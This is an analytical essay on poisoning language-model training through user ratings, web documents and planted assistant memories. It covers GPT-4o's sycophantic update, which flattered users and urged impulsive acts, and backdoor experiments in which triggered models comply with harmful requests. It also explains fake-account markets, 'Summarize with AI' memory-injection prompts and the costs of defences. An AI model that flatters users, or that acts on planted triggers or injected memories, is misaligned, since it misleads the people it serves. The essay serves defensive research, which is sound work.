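A developer first trains a language model on a large collection of text (pretraining), then adjusts it to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests (post-training). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt during post-training, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One of those signals can come from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

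Some methods train on the clicks directly. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), tries to make this quantity small for each rated answer:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since this training began, z is a baseline, β is a positive constant, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the answer becomes more likely. The curve flattens at both ends, which limits how hard a single click can push, but hundreds of clicks on the same kind of answer add up.

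Developers also train on the conversations themselves, so a user who corrects a chatbot or pastes in a document may supply text that a later version learns from. A chatbot with memory, by contrast, keeps notes about a user and consults them in later sessions, without changing the model that other people use. A false note affects only that user's account, unless the developer also trains on the conversation it came from.

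Developers collect users' ratings and conversations and use them in the model's next update, so they have more time to inspect the data than the operators of a spam filter do. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

### Which developers train on user data

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 23 July, Anthropic answers "Yes" for Claude Opus 5 to the question about data from users' interactions. The company may train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and on conversations that users rate with the feedback buttons. It may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models.

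Anthropic used to train on data from consumer accounts only if the user opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that the company had begun using this data unless the user opts out. The default affects security as well as privacy. An attacker will always leave the setting on, so the more honest users who also leave it on, the smaller the attacker's share of the data.

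OpenAI trains ChatGPT on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. It excludes business customers by default and does not train on Temporary Chats.

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the EU summaries available in July 2026. Meta (Muse Spark), OpenAI (GPT-5.5) and xAI (Grok 4.5) answered "Yes" to the question about user data. Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources. The companies report these answers themselves and nobody audits them. A "Yes" may also cover data from a company's other products, so it doesn't establish that the company trains on ratings.

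*GPAI Training Transparency*, by the research group AIAL, found 80 training summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It gave the summaries for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's completed form doesn't state how many ratings went into training, how much weight they carried, or how many one person could contribute. Anyone judging how easily users could steer these models would need all three figures.

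### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can make a model behave worse even without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

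The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It noted that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers. But the update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks may not be the only cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

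OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both measured what people liked at the time.

The company could correct the mistake within days because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. If a model misbehaved only on an obscure topic or after a rare phrase, few people would notice.

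### False facts planted through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a user with no special access could plant false information through ratings. Their attacker could write prompts and rate answers, but the model wrote every answer. The team simulated the attack rather than running it on a live service. They built training data to imitate the record such a user would leave, mixed in ordinary ratings from a public collection, and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

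In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. The team then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement, or between safe and unsafe code, and to answer open questions.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Bad option chosen, of two | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 65%, up from 5% | Model kept its original answer |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Model kept its original answer |
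| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure in 60% of answers |

When the researchers wrote the false examples about the animal directly into the training data, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time. Confining the attacker to prompts and ratings therefore weakened the attack but did not stop it. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

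The number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all pushed the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concerned other subjects and so did little to counteract them.

The planted facts mostly failed to appear in answers to open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The model kept its original answers about the animal and the financial news even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. The effect was also much smaller under Direct Preference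 Optimization (DPO), another training method, which learns from pairs of answers. With DPO, the shift towards the false statement about the animal was only 11%, and the false claim appeared in 5% of open answers.

A few hundred ratings can change a small model's preference between options it can already produce, but there is little evidence that they can make it produce a new falsehood unprompted. Commercial developers may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

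### Backdoors from 250 documents

An attacker can also publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1%. On that measure, a model trained on more data is better protected, because the attacker needs more documents to reach the same share. The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The hostile documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 0.1% of that training data would be about 155,000 documents.

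Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, found that 250 hostile training documents were enough to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave them 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

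The pattern also held in post-training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The attack needed about as many hostile examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), reports that backdoors planted in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived three further stages of clean training. Without the trigger, the models produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples. But only one of the two kinds of hostile document left a strong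 backdoor, and hostile documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Nobody seems to have shown that a backdoor from only 250 documents survives the full training of a model as large as those now on sale.

### How robust learning limits the damage

Suppose 1,000 honest people rate an answer from 1 to 10, and an attacker adds 100 ratings of 10. If the honest average is 3, the fakes raise the overall average to 3.6. A developer gets more protection by using the median, the middle rating when all are sorted. With 1,100 ratings, the median is around the 550th from the bottom. Since all the fakes are at the top, that rating is still an honest one, and it is 55% of the way up the honest ratings instead of halfway.

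For n honest ratings and k fake ones at the top, the median sits at this fraction of the way up the honest ratings:

1/2 + k / (2n)

While k is smaller than n, the median stays within the range of honest opinion. This is a typical robust guarantee, which limits the damage as long as the hostile share stays below a threshold, here one half. The median can still be inaccurate. With 500 fakes, it is already at the rating that three quarters of honest people's ratings fall below.

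A developer can also discard outliers, such as the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings. That stops crude fakes, but an attacker who gives a rating of 7 instead of 10 may get through. Bursztein recommends that spam filters cap each user's contribution, and a cap would help here too. The 200 hostile examples in *LLM Hypnosis* could have come from one busy account, but with a cap of five ratings per account the attacker would need 40 accounts.

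Some designs provably limit the damage that hostile documents can do to a whole model. A developer could use a fixed rule to split the training documents into 1,001 parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Each hostile document can then spoil only one model. If 700 models vote for the right answer and 301 for a wrong one, the attacker has to spoil 200 models to reverse the result, so 199 documents provably can't do it. The real protection is probably much better, since 100 documents were too few to corrupt even one model in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But each model would learn from only a thousandth of the text, and would be far weaker than one model trained on all of it.

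Per-user caps can conflict with privacy. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Anthropic would therefore have to apply any cap before that separation. Because it doesn't combine feedback with other conversations, it also loses one way to spot hostile raters, who may behave oddly in those conversations.

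### A vote with 201 fake approvals

Suppose a developer trains on an answer only if most raters approve it. Of 1,000 honest raters, 600 reject the answer and 400 approve it. An attacker who adds 201 fake approvals gets the answer accepted by 601 votes to 600.

The developer already uses a robust method, because the median of a set of yes-or-no votes is the majority. Each account is capped at one vote, and there are no outliers to discard, because a fake approval looks the same as the 400 honest ones. Only one vote in six is fake, which is below the threshold of one half, but that threshold protects the result only when honest people agree with each other. When they don't, the attacker can change the result with one vote more than the honest margin.

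With a bound of 200 fake votes, the attack costs about $20 if an account costs 10 cents and about $2,000 if an account costs $10, so the same bound offers much more protection in the second case. The price of an account depends on how the service checks new users and on the market for fake accounts, not on the training.

The developer could instead require a two-thirds majority. The attacker would then need 800 fake approvals, which would cost $80 or $8,000. But the stricter rule makes it cheaper to block good answers. If 700 of 1,000 honest raters approve an answer, 51 fake rejections are enough to block it, compared with at least 400 under a simple majority.

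The more honest users vote, the more fake votes an attacker needs to overturn the majority. If 100,000 have voted and split six to four against him, he needs 20,001 fake votes. If only ten have voted, with the same split, he needs three. Ratings therefore protect answers on popular subjects best, and an attacker can choose an unpopular one.

### Rare triggers and honest minorities

Backdoors and obscure facts are extreme cases of unpopular subjects. In *LLM Hypnosis*, no honest user had rated an answer about the made-up animal, so the attacker supplied 100% of the ratings on that subject but only 10% of all ratings. A guarantee based on the attacker's share of all the data doesn't account for this difference. Honest examples offset hostile ones only if they concern the same question, which helps explain why adding clean data did so little in both sets of experiments.

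The hostile documents are hard to find because there are so few of them. If ordinary documents were also 1,680 tokens long, the 250 hostile ones would be hidden among about 155 million. A filter that wrongly discarded one honest document in 1,000 would remove about 155,000 honest documents and catch at most 250 hostile ones.

A filter that treats rare text as suspect would first remove honest documents that look strange. Anthropic says that it deliberately includes languages with few speakers, such as Basque and Breton, and such a filter would tend to discard them. Ratings have the same problem. Suppose 10,000 people rate an answer about a common medicine, and 150 of them reject it because it leaves out a danger to people with a rare allergy. A rule that discards the most negative 2% of ratings removes all 150. A rule loose enough to keep them would also keep 100 hostile rejections, because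 the two groups' ratings look the same. To tell them apart, the developer would have to know something about the raters.

Robust methods would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o problem either. The clicks that favoured flattery seem to have come from large numbers of ordinary users, so the median user may have liked the flattery too.

### Reasons to expect better defences

One reason to expect defences to improve is that the attacker has to plant his examples before training, so the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. Souly and colleagues gave this as a reason for publishing their results. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, though they tested too few cases to predict how fast.

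There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that ratings are easy to exploit. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed collection may need many of them. That fits the weak results on open questions in *LLM Hypnosis*. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), part of the difficulty is that a preference only ranks one answer above another, so its effect on the model is less direct and harder to predict than that of a numerical reward. Newer attacks achieve more with fewer changes by choosing which stored preferences to reverse, but they require access to the developer's records, which an ordinary user does not have.

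The defences also have gaps. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, earlier work on training from a fixed collection of preferences dealt with random errors and changes in the mix of data. An attacker's errors all point the same way, so they don't cancel out as random errors mostly do.

A developer can avoid the problem in some subjects by learning only from feedback it trusts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a program checks each answer against fixed rules, an attacker has no outside ratings to corrupt. This suits mathematics and code, but no program can check whether advice to a grieving person was kind. The developer would also lose what users know about the model's failures, and hostile web documents could still enter the pretraining data.

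Filters don't have to be perfect to be useful. Anthropic removes duplicates and uses classifiers to screen the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, which should catch careless attacks. If a filter removes 60% of an attacker's documents, 250 become 100, and in the experiments of Souly and colleagues 100 were too few. The attacker can reply by planting 625. In general he has to plant:

documents planted = documents needed ÷ (1 − share caught)

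If a filter catches 99% of planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000. Like a botnet owner with free capacity, an attacker who can publish pages automatically at almost no cost may find that as easy as planting 250. It is much harder if each document has to get past a human editor or appear on a reputable site.

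## Controls outside the model: accounts, sources and payments

To mistrain a language model, an attacker needs accounts to plant ratings or conversations, or web pages that the developer will collect. Researchers studying spam asked whether many attackers shared each part of the trade, whether few suppliers offered it, what it cost to replace and whether its owner had a reason to act. AI developers own their sign-up pages, so they can act on accounts without persuading a bank or a court. But accounts are cheap to replace, because fake ones have sold for a few cents each since at least 2012.

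### What happened when Twitter removed millions of fake accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

The sellers had an inexpensive way around each of Twitter's checks. They confirmed sign-ups with Hotmail addresses that cost 3 cents or less. They apparently signed up through infected computers, and 79% of the accounts came from a unique IP address. When several sign-ups came from one address, Twitter showed a CAPTCHA, which the sellers' software failed 92% of the time but kept trying. The checks still raised the price of accounts, which averaged $47 per thousand with a confirmed email address and $30 without one.

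The researchers then looked for traces of the sellers' software. The software built account names by a fixed rule, such as a first name, a surname and a digit, and skipped steps that people usually take. One seller's program filled in the sign-up form in under a second. The researchers searched a year of registrations for these traces and found several million accounts. Twitter disabled them, which removed an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered. Few honest users seem to have lost accounts. Only 0.08% of the owners asked for theirs back, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent.

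The team immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten of the sellers, and 90% did not work on delivery. Two weeks later it bought another 6,879, and 54% did not work. Prices hardly changed, but at 4 cents per account, each working account effectively cost 40 cents at first and about 9 cents two weeks later, roughly double the old price. These sellers had also supplied only 10 to 20% of the accounts that Twitter flagged as spam in a typical month, so most spammers probably noticed no change.

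A sweep like this would be more useful to an AI developer than to Twitter, which cannot recall spam that people have already read. A developer that trains on last month's ratings can first discard those from every account it has since identified as fake. However, Thomas and colleagues warned that their patterns suited a single search through old records, because sellers would change their software once they learned of the patterns.

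### Phone numbers as a chokepoint

A phone number should cost more than an email address because someone has to buy a SIM card. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 others. The market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30 to 40% during their ten-month study.

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a set of slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, shows how account sellers avoided buying SIM cards. A free texting service gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. With that number a seller could claim five more from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, and each of those could register five Google accounts. Solving one CAPTCHA was therefore enough to register 25 accounts. Paid CAPTCHA solvers charged 70 cents per thousand, so the phone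 numbers for 1,000 accounts cost about 3 cents.

In January Google blocked the free phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each. Account prices returned to their earlier level. By April the share of accounts on sale that used the most abused carrier had fallen from 80% to 12%, and sellers had found some internet phone services that the team had not seen before.

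Google limited the use of each phone number because blocking whole carriers would have hurt too many people. Ten carriers supplied half the numbers behind abusive accounts, but more than 90% of registrations from most of those carriers were legitimate. Google still has such a limit, and its help page, *Verify your account*, advises people who reach it to use a friend's or relative's number. Fraudsters could also use their friends' numbers.

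The researchers recommended that companies regularly buy fake accounts and track the price, because a fall is a sign that one of their checks has failed. Anyone can now track prices for hundreds of services. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a public index of what sellers charge to receive a verification text. Prices in the year to July 2025 differed widely between countries, which the Cambridge researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification.

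| What the buyer gets | Published | Price each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter account | 2013 | 1 to 20 cents | Thomas and colleagues |
| Facebook account, phone-verified | 2013 | 45 cents to $1.50 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Google account, phone-verified | 2014 | 8.5 to 50 cents | Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues |
| Verification text, United Kingdom | 2025 | 10 cents | University of Cambridge |
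| Verification text, United States | 2025 | 26 cents | University of Cambridge |
| Verification text, Japan | 2025 | $4.93 | University of Cambridge |

The Facebook prices come from advertisements that nobody tested. The 2025 figures are for the text alone, and the buyer still has to set up the account.

SIM cards are partly a chokepoint, because nearly every seller of fake accounts depends on them. But one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to the Cambridge researchers, sellers recover the card's cost from buyers who want Facebook or Telegram accounts, then sell the remaining uses cheaply. A phone check on an AI service may therefore raise an attacker's costs very little.

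Laws have moved the trade around, much as the Chinese registry's rules moved spammers to Russian domains. Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers but still sold those of other countries. Buying the 201 fake approvals in the earlier voting example would cost about $52 at the American price and nearly $1,000 at the Japanese one. If a developer treats ratings from every country alike, an attacker can buy accounts wherever they are cheapest. Giving less weight to ratings from countries where accounts are cheap would also discount the ratings of honest people who live there.

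### Account networks on AI services

Large networks of fake accounts already operate on AI services, though their known purpose is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

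These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic does not report any attempt to steer Claude's training. They matter here because they suggest how many accounts one operator can obtain. If a developer used at most five ratings from each account, a network of 20,000 accounts could supply 100,000 ratings, 500 times the number that planted false claims in the small model in *LLM Hypnosis*. However, many of the accounts might have been useless for this, because resellers sent traffic through cloud platforms and the API, and some developers leave business customers' data out of training, as OpenAI does by default.

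Anthropic recognised the networks by signs such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. Forty accounts that each rate five answers would show hardly any of these signs.

The bans and checks have not ended the trade. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (Free Press Journal, September 2026) relayed Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers were using thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass their own customers' questions to Claude and present its answers as their own. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a summary of a CNBC report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Klein thought it very hard to stop them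 completely but worth slowing them down. The companies did not answer CNBC's questions. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts.

Controls seem to have raised the cost of access. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers have begun setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. A shell company costs much more than a 26-cent text, but the resellers evidently think access is worth the expense.

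Free credit is another reason to create accounts. Okta, which sells sign-in software, found a reseller called Poison Claude that pools new Amazon cloud accounts, each of which comes with $100 of free credit. It sells access to Claude for 5 to 15% of the official price and had 881 registered users. A phone number costs only a few dollars, so Amazon could hurt this business more by giving new accounts less credit than by checking phone numbers.

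Reporting Poison Claude to the companies it relied on had mixed results. After Okta complained, Cloudflare, which shields websites and hides where they are hosted, put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site. But by 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act on a second domain the service used. McColo went offline because two network companies chose to drop it as a customer, and not every supplier can be relied on to do the same.

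Closing payment accounts is even less promising against account sellers. Poison Claude takes cryptocurrency. Savage doubted that ordinary shoppers would follow a spam shop to unusual payment methods, but someone who buys 400 fake accounts is probably more willing to use them.

### Proof of origin for web text

Web pages come with less information about their source than ratings do, because no account is attached to them. A developer's crawler can still verify which domain it is reading by checking the site's certificate over an encrypted connection. DKIM lets Gmail verify roughly the same thing about a message. An attacker's own domain passes both checks, however.

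Knowing the domain lets a developer limit how much its model learns from any one source. Suppose the developer accepts at most five pages from a domain with no history. An attacker who needs 250 documents then needs 50 domains, which cost about $50 at 2010 bulk prices. If a filter also catches 99% of the attacker's pages, the attack takes 25,000 pages on 5,000 domains, or $5,000. Having to wait until each domain has a history would probably hinder the attacker more than the fees.

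Gmail can judge a new domain quickly because recipients complain about its mail. A page that an attacker wrote for a crawler draws few, if any, complaints because hardly anyone reads it. A model developer would have to work out a domain's reputation without the complaints that made reputation so useful against spam.

The domain is also weak evidence of who wrote a page on a forum, a code-sharing site or an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Microsoft (2026) warns that once an assistant treats a site as an authority, it may also trust the comments posted there. Phishers similarly exploit the good reputation of large cloud networks. Forums and similar sites would have to vouch for each author to fix this, and they have little reason to do that work for AI companies.

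A developer can more easily check that a page has not changed. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can put new text at the old address. If the list also includes a fingerprint of each page, a short code computed from its content, the developer can discard pages that no longer match. The fingerprint does not help if the page was already deceptive when the collector first saw it.

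The best-known example of websites apparently aimed at AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of around 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspected they were meant for crawlers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of the answers and references to the network in 8%. Most of those references came in reply to questions that few reliable sources covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in reliable coverage and that the evidence for deliberate "grooming" was weak.

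The two tests used different kinds of questions. NewsGuard chose claims the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. The lower figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, though they come from a small set of questions. Neither test shows that the sites changed a trained model, because a chatbot that searches the web while it answers can cite a page that was never in its training data. If live search explains the results, chatbot operators can keep a blocklist of domains, as mail providers do, though the network can get around it by registering more, as spammers did.

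### Companies that plant recommendations

The attack most like commercial spam targets the memory an assistant keeps about each user. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant recommendations in that memory. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products.

The company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or in an email. The button links to a chatbot, and the link's address contains a prompt that is already entered when the chatbot opens. The prompt is a request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves this as one of the user's preferences, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks which product to buy and has forgotten the button.

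Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time. Several previously reported tricks no longer worked when Microsoft tried them. The 50 prompts came from links in email traffic, so they don't show how many websites carry such buttons.

Companies that use these buttons are in a similar position to the Storm botnet's owners, who paid almost nothing for each extra message. Free software creates the buttons, and its makers promise to "build presence in AI memory". If assistants learn to ignore nine in ten of these instructions, a company still loses nothing by leaving the button up, and the tenth gets through. A better filter alone will therefore not make the practice unprofitable.

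Banks are badly placed to help. The companies planting recommendations take card payments from ordinary customers, but the goods they sell are lawful. Visa acts on complaints from brand owners whose rights a sale infringes, and a planted recommendation infringes nobody's trademark. If the card networks went further and closed accounts over a seller's advertising methods, they would add to the power that critics already object to. The websites that distribute the button software could remove it, but it only writes a link, which any web designer can do in minutes. Pressure from advertisers would not work either, because the advertisers are doing the planting.

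The developers of the assistants have more control. Microsoft lists link formats for only five assistants (Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok), so a few firms could close this route by refusing to save memories from prompts that arrive through links, or by asking the user first. They could also penalize any company they catch by no longer recommending it. A software firm with customers and a reputation cannot easily change its name to escape that penalty, whereas a pill shop could replace its domain for a dollar.

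A dishonest company could exploit such a penalty, though, by sending out buttons that praise a competitor so that assistants penalize that competitor, much as criminals have offered to turn Gmail's complaint system against honest senders. Developers could guard against this by acting only on buttons that appear on the praised company's own site.

Planted memories would also get past the account controls. If a developer trains on its users' conversations, and planted memories make the assistant praise the same company in thousands of them, the next version of the model could learn that praise. Every account involved would belong to a real person with a real phone number, so phone and identity checks would pass them all, just as SPF and DKIM pass a message from a hijacked mailbox.

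### Where the comparison with spam fails

Losing its bank hurt a pill shop because the shop had to collect money from the public. A government spreading propaganda has no customers, and neither does a vandal or a criminal who wants a coding assistant to produce insecure code. Phishers had none either, and the campaign against merchant accounts left them alone. Such attackers still have to buy accounts or hosting, but these cost so little that they can do so without income from customers.

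Attackers who poison training data also need far less volume than spammers. The Storm botnet sent about 12 million pharmacy spam messages for each order, so adding even a fraction of a cent to the cost of each message could ruin the business. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, so adding a dollar to the cost of each document would raise an attacker's costs by only $250.

People who attack a language model have a harder time than spammers learning whether they have succeeded. A spammer can send drafts to his own Gmail account until one reaches the inbox. Attackers who plant documents or ratings may wait months for the next version of a model, cannot see how much of their material the developer kept, and have to start again if the attack failed. They would probably plant far more than the minimum to be safe, which makes them easier to notice.

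AI developers also have an advantage over mail providers. A mail provider has to accept messages from strangers because people want that from email, but an AI developer can let anybody use its chatbot and still choose whose ratings it learns from. It could, for example, require six months of ordinary paid use. At $20 a month, 40 accounts would then cost an attacker $4,800, compared with about $10 for 40 verification texts. Account sellers already age their stock, and one that Thomas and colleagues used delivered accounts with a median age of 323 days. But those accounts had been idle, so they would not meet a requirement for paid use.

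The choice also reduces the harm from mistakes. A charity loses its readers when Gmail wrongly refuses its newsletter, but a user whose ratings a developer wrongly ignores can go on using the chatbot and may never know. The mistakes matter more if they fall on one group, such as people who can't afford a subscription, because the model would then learn mainly from everyone else.

Identity checks would raise the price of an account the most, but they also take the most privacy from users. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government identity document and a live selfie, according to Okta. OpenAI requires a check for some of its models. In the Hacker News thread *OpenAI now requires ID verification and won't refund API credits*, a user called retube describes refusing to give personal data to an outside firm, cancelling a subscription and moving to DeepSeek. One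 customer's reaction is weak evidence of how others would respond, but the people most likely to refuse include those who ask a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a violent partner, and their ratings on those subjects would be hard to replace.

Defenders of identity checks can answer that a developer needs them only for people whose ratings it will learn from, and that an outside firm could confirm that someone is a real and distinct person without passing on a name. The outside firm would still hold the documents. Okta suggests requiring a passkey, a sign-in credential tied to the user's device that reveals nothing about who the user is. Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That is weak evidence that they prevent fraud, since fraudsters have had little reason to use them while so many services don't require one, and Okta sells the feature.

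### Which defence to build first

Few people have argued openly about the order in which developers should build these defences for models that keep learning, so the best guide to people's views is what they recommend.

The argument for starting with robust learning is that it works regardless of the attacker's goal or means of access. It covers web text, where there is no sign-up page, and it doesn't need help from Cloudflare or Visa or require users to identify themselves. Souly and colleagues come close to this position when they rely on developers to inspect their own data and finished models.

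People who study the account trade focus on making accounts harder to create. Thomas and colleagues concluded that disrupting the trade for long would take more expensive registration and detection at sign-up. The Cambridge researchers want rules on SIM cards, and Okta considers anything less than stronger credentials at sign-up insufficient. None of them was writing about training data, but checking who sent a rating, unlike discarding outliers, does not penalise honest people with unusual opinions, because it does not involve judging the rating itself.

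Elie Bursztein, who worked on both problems at Google, has supported both kinds of defence. He co-wrote the study of phone-verified accounts and recommended the cap on each user's contribution to a spam filter's training. Anthropic also combines both kinds against distillation. It looks for coordinated accounts, verifies some kinds of customer, shares evidence with other developers and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying.

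The case for using both is partly arithmetic. If a developer caps the ratings it uses from each account and filters out some of the hostile ones, the attacker's bill is:

cost = ratings needed × price of an account ÷ (cap × (1 − share caught))

Take an attacker who needs 200 ratings, as in *LLM Hypnosis*.

| Defence | Accounts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at 26 cents, no cap, no filter | 1 | $0.26 |
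| Accounts at $5, no cap, no filter | 1 | $5 |
| Accounts at 26 cents, cap of five ratings | 40 | $10 |
| The same cap, and a filter that catches 90% | 400 | $104 |
| The same cap and filter, accounts at $5 | 400 | $2,000 |

A per-account cap achieves little while accounts are cheap, and expensive accounts achieve almost nothing without a cap, because an attacker needs only one. Together with the filter, the two measures raise the attacker's cost by a factor of nearly 8,000. The real gain would be smaller, since an attacker who buys better accounts is also likely to write ratings that the filter misses.

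A cost of $2,000 would still not stop a company with a product to promote, let alone a government. Raising the attacker's cost to $100,000 with the same cap and filter would require each account to cost $250. That probably means requiring a verified identity or about a year of paid use, and a developer that required either would also stop learning from most of its honest users.
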